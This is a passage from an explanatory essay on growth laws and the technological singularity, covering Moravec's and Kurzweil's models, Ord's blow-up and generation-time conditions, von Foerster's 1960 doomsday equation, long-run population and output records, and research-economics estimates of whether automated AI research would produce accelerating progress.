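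If computers do the research, this assumption leads to V = −1/t, leaving out constants, where t rises from negative values to zero. V is 0.1 at t = −10, 1 at t = −1 and 100 at t = −0.01, and it becomes infinite at t = 0. This is the r = 2 law of the growth equation. Moravec remarked that an observer near t = −1 might mistake the curve for an exponential.

He also kept the same assumption but varied who does the research. If people do all of it at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to people's work, V stays close to that exponential until late, then rises to a singularity. If human research alone would double computing power every two years, the combined curve is less than 1% above Moore's law 14 years before the singularity and about 55% above it three years before. A long exponential record therefore doesn't count against a later singularity, provided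 that machines have contributed little to the research so far.

Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that V = exp(W) was too optimistic. New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through a larger store of it may take more computation. Moravec weakened the assumption to see when the singularity would disappear. It still occurred with V = exp(√W), in which each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by a smaller factor. It also occurred with V = W², which follows if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing to the research, that version gives W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2 (about 1.57). Only V = W gave exponential growth instead. In 1999 Moravec could place the threshold only between V = W and V = W². His 2003 result on exponents places it immediately above V = W.

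In his exchange with More, Kurzweil concluded that the difference between the singularity as a "wall" and as a "surge" "results from a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". More had used "wall" to mean a prediction horizon, a time beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. Kurzweil took it to mean that change becomes infinite. This is a stronger condition, because change can become too fast for people to understand without becoming infinite.

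The V = W and V = W² models differ in whether better computers lead people to build more of them. They do only in the V = W² model, and that alone is enough to produce a singularity.

### The double exponential that wasn't

Kurzweil still had to explain why the doubling time of computing power had shrunk over the twentieth century, which a simple exponential can't do. He added a third quantity, N, for spending on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially at a rate of its own. Knowledge then grows at a speed proportional to N × V. In the 2002 exchange he printed this solution:

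V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

He called it a double exponential, but it isn't one. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the expression reduces to a constant raised to t², and the growth rate rises by the same number of percentage points every year. The true solution has an exponential inside the exponent, which makes the growth rate itself rise by a constant percentage. Kurzweil gave it correctly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*:

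W = W0 × exp((c1c2c3/c4) × e^(c4t))

This mistake can have a large effect. Suppose a growth rate rises from 10% to 20% a year over one decade. If it keeps adding ten points per decade, it reaches 40% after 30 years, and the quantity has grown about 1,800-fold. If it doubles every decade instead, it reaches 80%, and the quantity has grown about 24,000-fold. Sandberg repeats the mistake in his survey, where he derives an exponential of t² and labels it a double exponential. The mistake doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because the curve he fitted to actual machines and used for his dates has the correct form.

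A more serious problem is that, as Sandberg points out, Kurzweil gave no clear reason why N, the spending on computing, should grow at a fixed rate of its own. Neither version of the formula reaches infinity in finite time. But if growing knowledge makes the economy larger, some of the extra wealth will presumably go to computing, and any such feedback brings the finite-time singularity back. Even weak feedback is enough. If spending rises as the tenth root of knowledge, so that a thousandfold gain in knowledge only doubles spending, the result is the growth equation with r = 1.1.

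This objection is awkward for Kurzweil because his verbal statement of the law of accelerating returns includes this feedback, but his equation leaves it out. The simplest equation for the law as he states it would produce a literal singularity, which he doesn't believe in.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the family dA/dt = kA^r, every law that grows faster than exponentially (r above 1) reaches infinity at a definite date. Other families include laws that grow faster than exponentially without ending in a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a test for whether a law ends in a singularity, which applies to any law of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of growth at level A.

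The test adds up travel time. If a car covers each kilometre at a known speed, the time for the whole trip is the sum of the times for each kilometre. In the same way, climbing a small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), and the time to climb from the starting level A0 all the way to infinity is

t* = ∫ (1/f(A)) dA, from A0 to infinity

If this integral is finite, the curve reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero throughout, or growth stalls. In the worked example with r = 1.5, the integral is 20 years. With r = 1, it is infinite, because each of the infinitely many doublings takes the same amount of time.

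If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach a given A is the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A) plus a constant. This increases extremely slowly but has no upper bound, so A grows as a double exponential and does not reach infinity in finite time.

Moravec had found the same behaviour in 2003 with a slight variant, A(1 + log A), which has the advantage that it can start from A = 1. With k = 0.1 as before, it can be set beside the r = 1.5 curve:

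| Year | k × A(1 + log A) | k × A^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 18 | 156 | 100 |
| 19 | 295 | 400 |
| 19.9 | 553 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 595 | infinite |
| 50 | about 10^64 | – |

The curve without a singularity is higher for more than 18 of the first 20 years. An observer who compared the two curves in year 18 and assumed that the faster one would reach a singularity would be wrong. The curve without a singularity still grows enormously, passing 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, soon after year 52.

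Kurzweil preferred this kind of law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he derived it from the value of networks. When the number of people on the internet doubles, its value to each of them rises only slightly, roughly as the logarithm of its size, so the total value of a network of n people is proportional to n log n. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which Kurzweil considered an overstatement. If the speed at which knowledge grows depends on the amount of knowledge in the way a network's value depends on its size, Metcalfe's rule leads to a singularity and Kurzweil's does not.

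Ord reached the A log A law independently and offers a similar justification. He supposes that A is the number of AI researchers at work, and that each becomes slightly more productive as the others' findings spread, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. He concedes that the law occupies a narrow range. Squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again, and if ideas become harder to find as research advances, growth could easily be too slow to stay in that range.

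Data cannot establish that a singularity is coming, because his blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and data cover only the levels that technology has already passed. Strong feedback so far is still some evidence for one. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This has the same form as Kurzweil's misprinted formula and stays finite at every date.

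The choice of scale, which can make acceleration appear or disappear, matters less here. If A becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so people who disagree about whether to plot A or log A will still agree about whether there is a singularity. They may disagree if they use two measures and only one has a ceiling. For example, engineers rate a machine by the average time between its failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, even though the machine has only stopped making mistakes. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to recognise that it was a product of the coordinates. An infinite time horizon in METR's sense would also be a coordinate singularity.

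### The time it takes to go round the loop

All these equations treat growth as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately began producing more. But AI research proceeds in rounds. Developers design a system, train it and then use it to develop the next one, so the new system contributes nothing until its round is over. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

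If every round takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, however strong the feedback, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. If improvements in the r = 1.5 example take effect once a year, each year adds 0.1 × A^1.5 to A. In year 20, when the continuous curve reaches infinity, A is only about 53. It reaches about 6 × 10^15 by year 30, which is still finite, and keeps growing.

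In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) reach the same conclusion about models in which new things arise by combining old ones. A stock of M elements allows 2^M − 1 combinations, so growth is explosive if a fixed fraction of them succeeds. The continuous version of their model has a finite-time singularity, but the stepwise version does not. They argue that the singularity comes from the continuous approximation, since real inventions and discoveries come one at a time.

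But if the rounds get shorter, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord proves that it requires two conditions. First, the generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps. Second, A must grow without bound, though the gain in each round can be tiny.

Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy the Zeno condition, because they add up to 1. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, even though they also shrink towards zero. Their total has no upper bound, although it grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 generations to pass 10.

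Neither condition can compensate for the other. If the nth round takes a time of 1/n, there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A, which is far faster growth than under any law mentioned so far. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01, which is slightly shorter, A reaches infinity after about 100.6 units of time, even if each round adds only 1/n to A. The outcome depends on a small difference in how fast the rounds shorten, and hardly at all on what happens within each round.

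The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process in 1985 that meets both conditions. Ord presents a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over improving the hardware. After the first doubling the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

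Solomonoff's own model also included the money spent on AI. Sandberg calculated how soon it would produce a singularity at different levels of spending, counting from the point at which machines approach human ability and assuming an initial doubling time of four years. At one level of spending, the singularity comes in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes between 21 and 22. The feedback is so strong that cutting spending a hundredfold delays the singularity by less than two decades.

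Hardly anyone expects generation times to shrink to zero. Ord's examples of improvement loops take from seconds (rewriting the software around a model) to decades (replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips). The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a system better, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. If generation times level off at some minimum, and each round improves A by a constant percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential, though much faster than people achieved alone. The growth rate keeps rising during the transition, so the curve looks super-exponential. Ord considers this sequence quite plausible, and expects A to approach a ceiling in a final phase.

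Doubling times are a poor substitute for generation times in this analysis. In the once-a-year version of the r = 1.5 example, A grows roughly 39,000-fold in the thirtieth year, or a doubling every 24 days. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but there is no singularity because each round still takes a year. A forecaster would need to know how long AI companies take to go from one generation of systems to the next, and how far that time could fall, to tell whether a singularity is possible. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

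His result makes a literal singularity much less likely than the continuous equations suggest, but progress could still be very fast. He notes that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, with no explosion in the mathematical sense.

### What a curve that runs to infinity can predict

Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally. Kurzweil doesn't, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Where a formula gives infinity, he assumes that it stops applying just before that point.

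Sandberg describes an argument from economic theory that would exclude such formulas. On this argument, knowledge can't become infinite in finite time, which excludes every r above 1, and it can't have grown from nothing at a definite date, which excludes every r below 1. (In the worked example, the r = 0.5 curve is at zero 20 years before the start.) That leaves only the exponential. Sandberg replies that the argument requires an equation to hold for all time, which a highly simplified model of a complicated process doesn't need to do. He is right, and exponential growth would fail a similar test. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and biologists still use the exponential to describe them even though it would eventually predict more bacteria than there are atoms.

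A model with a limited range can still make distinctive predictions within it. Suppose the r = 1.5 law holds until A reaches 10,000 and then fails. A reaches that level in year 19.8, about ten weeks before the law would take it to infinity. Under the exponential with the same starting rate, A reaches it in year 92. The two predictions of when technology will be 10,000 times more capable are about seven decades apart, and we could test them against events without deciding what infinity would mean. More generally, Ord points out that a hyperbola may fit only a short stretch of time and still fit a very large range of capabilities.

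Researchers disagree about how to interpret the date of the infinity. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, regard such dates as signs of an approaching "change of regime", much as a singularity in an equation of physics marks the point where the equation stops working. Bellina and colleagues argue that because their models contain no scarce resources or other limits, the date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite does not indicate when real limits will take effect. The step-by-step calculation supports them. With yearly rounds, the r = 1.5 process passes year 20 at a level of 53 without a change of regime. The date is a real deadline only if the rounds are very short compared with the time remaining. A curve can also fail early. World population stopped following Heinz von Foerster's 1960 hyperbola around 1970, more than half a century before the curve's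 predicted infinity.

Most singularitarians care about machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, which doesn't require infinite growth. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) calls this a weak singularity and distinguishes it from a strong one, in which machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. Kendiukhov's example assumes that a human brain has 100 times the power of the best computers and that computers double in power every 18 months, so they catch up after about ten years. AI systems then take over the engineering, growth switches to the r = 2 law, and the model reaches infinity 2.2 years later.

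Kendiukhov argues that a strong singularity would settle all disputes about definitions, because an intelligence that grows without limit must pass any threshold. That holds only if the measure of intelligence captures everything that matters. Kendiukhov uses processor performance as the measure, and Ord points out that even a system with unlimited computing power might be weak at work whose quality no program can check. The weak singularity has the same measurement problem, but it depends much less on the growth law. If A log A or a plain exponential replaces the r = 2 law in Kendiukhov's example, intelligence no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but machines still catch up with people in the tenth year.

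## What the long record of human growth shows

A long enough record ought to show which of these growth laws history has followed. World population is the longest record for human societies. It is a reasonable stand-in for technology before about 1800, when better tools and crops mostly led to more people rather than richer ones.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

The best-known attempt to fit this record is *Doomsday*, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in *Science* in November 1960. They suspected that humans are an exception to the usual assumption in population biology that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers level off, but people can communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. If larger populations form better coalitions, the percentage growth rate should rise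 as the population grows.

To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. The best-fitting curve was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people in year t. The exponent is so close to 1 that population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. In the growth equation, this corresponds to an r of about 2. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

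The population curve becomes infinite at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that the exact day was a joke. November 13 was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, and it fell on a Friday in 2026. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so it pointed to some time between 2021 and 2032.

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was robust. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years using the population figures of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extend the record by only 4%, but this was much riskier than it sounds, because the curve rises from three billion people to infinity in those last few decades. They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which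 is believable, and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* said the forecast rested on "earnest and scholarly equations", but the article was mainly an argument for birth control. It said that food technology had always kept up with population, so future generations would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". It called for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding population steady, which would require families to average just over two children. Luis Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before the planet's limits forced them to.

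### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

| Mid-year | Doomsday equation | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades the world had more people than the equation predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says population began to fall below the prediction in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still above the prediction in 1994, but found that the data up to 2010 no longer supported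 the model.

The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. The formula required growth of about 1.6% a year in 1963 and 2.7% in 1990. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that growth peaked in the 1960s. The peak was above 2%, faster than the formula required, so population got ahead of the curve. The rate then fell, and in the mid-1970s it dropped below the formula's, but population was far enough ahead that the total took almost two more decades to fall behind. In 1987 the total alone still made the equation look accurate, although growth had stopped accelerating years before.

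When the date arrived, most commentators pointed out that the worry had reversed. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, reports that demographers in dozens of countries are now concerned about falling birth rates. The mathematician Sarah Hart, in *News just in* (2026), observes that the population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four billion and another 48 to reach eight billion. She jokes that growth has slowed to "merely exponential". Growth is now slower than exponential, since the percentage rate has been falling for half a century and is below 1%.

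Cohen objected that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation does leave out that choice, but the criticism is unfair to the article, which urged people to make it. Global births per thousand people have since halved, about the cut the article called for.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a less vague mechanism than coalitions against nature. In his model, each person has a small chance of having a useful idea, which everyone else can then use. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology produces more food from the same land, so more children survive and the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence level. The larger population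 then has new ideas faster.

In Kremer's model, output is A × p^α × T^(1−α), where A is technology, p is population, T is land and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 2/3, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually feeds about 3% more people. Since technology improves at a rate proportional to p, doubling the population also doubles its percentage growth rate, which is the r = 2 law again.

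Kremer also used a test that did not depend on total world population. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have progressed faster. By about 1500, the ranking by technology and population density matched the ranking by land area, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The result supports the link from people to ideas, although there were only five regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

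The link from output to people broke. As societies became richer, parents had fewer children, and Kremer's full model allows for this by making population growth fall once incomes are high enough. People can still have ideas that raise output, but the gains now go into higher incomes instead of larger populations. If the population is constant, technology in Kremer's equation grows at a constant percentage rate. The end of hyperbolic population growth therefore counts against expecting a singularity from the old trend, but it's compatible with steady exponential progress.

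The hyperbolic curve would have failed soon anyway, because human reproduction has a minimum generation time and no amount of food could have made population grow fast enough to stay on it. Even Kenya's population, one of the fastest-growing in the world around 1980, grew by slightly under 4% a year. The doomsday equation required world population to grow that fast by about 2002, and faster still after that.

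### AI workers as the missing population

Singularitarians can reply that AI would restore the link between economic output and the number of minds having ideas. A company can't turn its profits into more human researchers at will, because people take two decades to raise and educate. If an AI system could do the same research, the company could buy more chips and run more copies. This would restore the link even if no copy were cleverer than a person.

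This reply assumes that AI systems can do essentially all of the research, including the physical experiments. If humans still have to do a necessary part of it, their numbers will continue to limit the pace. It also assumes that people will spend a large share of the extra output on more AI workers, and those workers will find new ideas instead of duplicating each other's.

Most importantly, the argument assumes that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. Suppose the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the level of technology. If ideas stay equally easy to find, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever technology doubles, and growth again follows the r = 2 law. But if each doubling of technology also doubles the research needed for the next 1% improvement, the two effects cancel and growth is only exponential. If the difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows despite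 the additional researchers. We can use the population record to show that such a loop once operated among humans, but not to determine how strong it would be among machines.

### Roodman's forecast from world output

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar law to economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BC. Von Foerster and colleagues had treated every departure from their curve as noise around a fixed path. Roodman instead built chance into the growth process, so that a plague or an unusually inventive century affects all later growth. His model can therefore generate many possible futures and give a range of dates.

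In Roodman's fit, the growth rate rises by roughly half each time output doubles, which corresponds to an r of about 1.5. The median date for infinite output is 2047. He did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the model omitted something, such as natural resources. When he allowed production to use up resources, the modeled economy could explode and then collapse.

The date deserves little weight as a forecast. Growth over the past half-century has been slower than the model predicts, and the model does not separately account for the fall in birth rates that explains much of the difference. The ancient part of the output series is also not independent evidence, since researchers mostly estimated it by multiplying population by an income close to subsistence. Roodman's work is more useful for showing that if the old feedback returned, the resulting acceleration could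 take decades instead of centuries.

### One hyperbola or several stages

All this assumes that a single law held for most of history. A simple check is to plot 1 divided by population against time. If population follows a hyperbola with r = 2, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the date of the singularity.

Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, uses this plot to argue that population and output each grew hyperbolically for two million years, until about 1950. He rejects the idea that the Industrial Revolution began a new kind of growth. On an ordinary chart a hyperbola seems to take off suddenly, much like Kelly's exponentials, but on this plot it is a straight line, with no point where the pattern of growth changes. However, his fitted constants put the population singularity in about 2045 and the output singularity in 1979,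 so even his account does not give them a shared date.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, makes the same plot with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that the line bends. He divides the record into four stages:

| Period | Pattern of growth | What it leads to if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | 0.2 billion people today |
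| 3000 BCE–1700 CE | Somewhat faster than exponential | 0.8 billion people today and a singularity in 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Hyperbolic | A singularity in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slowing | A peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 |

One equation covers the first two stages by adding an exponential term, proportional to population, to a hyperbolic term, proportional to population squared. The squared term is negligible when the population is small, and it becomes the larger of the two only around 1200. Kremer's kind of feedback may therefore have existed all along, but it was weak. Around 1700 it became about four times as strong, which made the projected singularity 1,100 years earlier. On these figures, a forecast made in Elizabeth I's time would have put doomsday around 3130, not within 110 years of 2026.

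Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step from 1700 to 2000. The timing fits this explanation poorly, since China's population roughly doubled in the eighteenth century for reasons unrelated to steam engines. His forecast of a population peak in 2030 also looks doubtful. DeGeurin puts the current population at about 8.3 billion, already above the predicted maximum, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. Hart cites a projected peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

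### How much anyone knows about ancient populations

The case for one long hyperbola depends on early population estimates, which vary widely. For AD 1, the estimates collected by the US Census Bureau range from 170 million to 400 million, while the doomsday equation gives 95 million. For the year 1000, the collected estimates range from 254 million to 345 million, while the equation gives about 190 million. Von Foerster and colleagues reported a good fit over two millennia, but by these later estimates the fit is poor, and population grew more slowly in the first millennium than the hyperbola requires.

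The economic historian Timothy Guinnane objects to using long-run population estimates at all. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), he argues that the standard series often have little evidence behind them, yet researchers treat them as data. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) makes a similar criticism of long-run growth models and finds the evidence for steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution weak.

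The errors can also create false patterns. If a compiler has two guesses 5,000 years apart and fills the gap by assuming steady growth, that stretch will look exponential whatever actually happened. This uncertainty affects Yakovenko's early exponential stage as much as Nielsen's hyperbola. The data do show that growth was far faster after 1700 than in antiquity, but they are too poor to show whether it sped up smoothly or in jumps.

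### Hanson's exponential eras

The economist Robin Hanson reads the record as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two million years of estimated world output with a few exponential eras, each much faster than the one before. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he put the doubling time of output at about 250,000 years among hunters, 900 years among farmers and 15 years under industry.

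The move to farming made growth almost 280 times faster, and the move to industry made it 60 times faster. If another step of similar size occurred, output would double somewhere between every three weeks and every three months. At the slower rate, the economy would grow 16-fold in a year. Hanson notes that each earlier era multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one began. Output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, so he thought a new era might begin within the century, though he wrote in his 2000 paper that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this.

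Hanson's model produces a break in history without a growth law that runs to infinity. If growth followed a single hyperbola, it should have kept accelerating, so the slowdown since the 1970s counts against that theory. In Hanson's model, growth is fairly steady between steps, so a long period without a step is little evidence about whether another is coming. His forecast is therefore hard to refute before the century is over. It also generalises from only two earlier steps, and the estimated size of the first depends on guesses about prehistoric output.

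The pattern of past steps doesn't show what would cause the next one. Hanson's candidate, developed in *The Age of Em* (2016), is software copies of individual human brains. Companies could run as many copies as they had hardware for, and the number of workers would again grow as fast as the economy could pay for them.

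## Machines that help to build better machines

A trend in AI can rise at a steady percentage rate for decades without causing a break in history. Singularitarians expect a break because AI can take over the research that drives the trend. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that if people built an ultraintelligent machine, it would be a better designer than they are and would improve on their work. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make".

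The argument gives a good reason to think a better machine is possible, but an explosion also requires the process to repeat, with each system designing the next. Ord points out that Good assumed this without stating it. The gains must not shrink too fast either. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that one designs another that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

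### When one improvement leads to more than one other

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the missing condition with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

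For AI, k is the number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of one more before the process stops, and if k is 0.9, it leads to nine more. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains 117 improvements, and the rounds keep growing.

The growth of the chain reaction also depended on generation time. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, released as the products of earlier splits broke down. Without them, k would have been only 0.9946, so they limited how fast the reaction could grow. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

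In one of the three outcomes Yudkowsky describes for AI, k is below 1 and self-improvement fizzles. One argument for this outcome is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. If the gain is the natural logarithm of the work, 1,000 units of work give a gain of 6.9, and reinvesting that gain as further work increases it by only 0.1%.

If k is slightly above 1, he expects "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and no single system matters much. He attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson.

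With k well above 1, he expects an explosion. He argues that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce each gain in intelligence. People could not use what they gained from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or buying more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. This is a real difference between AI and earlier technologies, but it doesn't establish how large k is.

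### The condition in research economics

Economists have a model of research that makes the condition more precise. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain why growth stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers rose:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects duplicated work and poor coordination. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate halves every time technology doubles.

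Ord shows how AI changes the result. Suppose AI systems can do all of the research, and let A be the efficiency of their software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With a quantity C of computing power, the amount of research labour is therefore

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the familiar growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with

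r = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also get harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Growth is therefore explosive only if λ is greater than β. The table compares two values of β, assuming λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes one year.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Change in the percentage growth rate with each doubling | +23% | −13% |
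| Length of the second doubling | 9.7 months | 13.8 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 4.7 years | 20 years |
| Long-run result | Infinity after 5.3 years | Ever slower doublings |

The left-hand column reaches infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero, but the first few doublings would be fast even if they didn't.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1, because C can grow. Ord holds C fixed because he assumes that efficiency would grow much faster than the stock of chips. If computing power instead grows exponentially, efficiency in the β = 1 case eventually grows exponentially too, at λ/(β − λ) times the rate of computing power. That multiple is four here, so if computing power doubled every year, efficiency would eventually double every three months. An accelerationist could accept this without expecting a mathematical singularity.

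The model covers a large increase in the number of AI researchers, but not in their intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. He adds that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of the return on research

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that each doubling of cognitive research input to AI software produces about 1.2 doublings of output, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It also cites Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of computing efficiency, depending on the area of AI.

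These figures correspond to λ/β rather than r. In Jones's model, if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. λ/β is above 1 exactly when r is, so both tests have the same threshold. Converting λ/β to r requires a value for λ. If λ is 0.8, the central estimate gives an r of about 1.13, and the range is −0.2 to 1.58.

At the central estimate, each doubling takes about 9% less time than the one before. Growth is slower than linear at the bottom of the range and strongly explosive at the top. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, which is reasonable given such a wide range.

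The range is hard to narrow with historical data because the number of researchers and the computing power available for experiments have grown together. If the experiments produced most of the gains, adding AI researchers without adding chips would help much less than these figures suggest. A chip running an AI researcher is also unavailable for experiments.

### Three loops with different delays

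Software is only one part of AI development. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops and estimate the chance that each would produce accelerating progress after full automation.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance when combined with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | – |
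| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run more chip factories | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% |

They expect companies to automate software research first, because it needs no physical work and AI companies have access to their own staff's work and can generate the training data themselves. Chip design depends more on specialised knowledge that experts at other companies pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robotics.

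The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to produce an explosion because it can grow without any new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives exponential growth. If the robots also improve their own design, growth becomes faster than exponential, unless scarce materials limit it. Weak returns in software would therefore not rule out an explosion, but they might delay it until new factories are built.

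These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish acceleration from the initial speed-up from replacing human researchers with AI. Progress could become several times faster during this replacement and then slow down again. They would still call that an intelligence explosion if the initial speed-up were large enough.

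### Thorstad's objections

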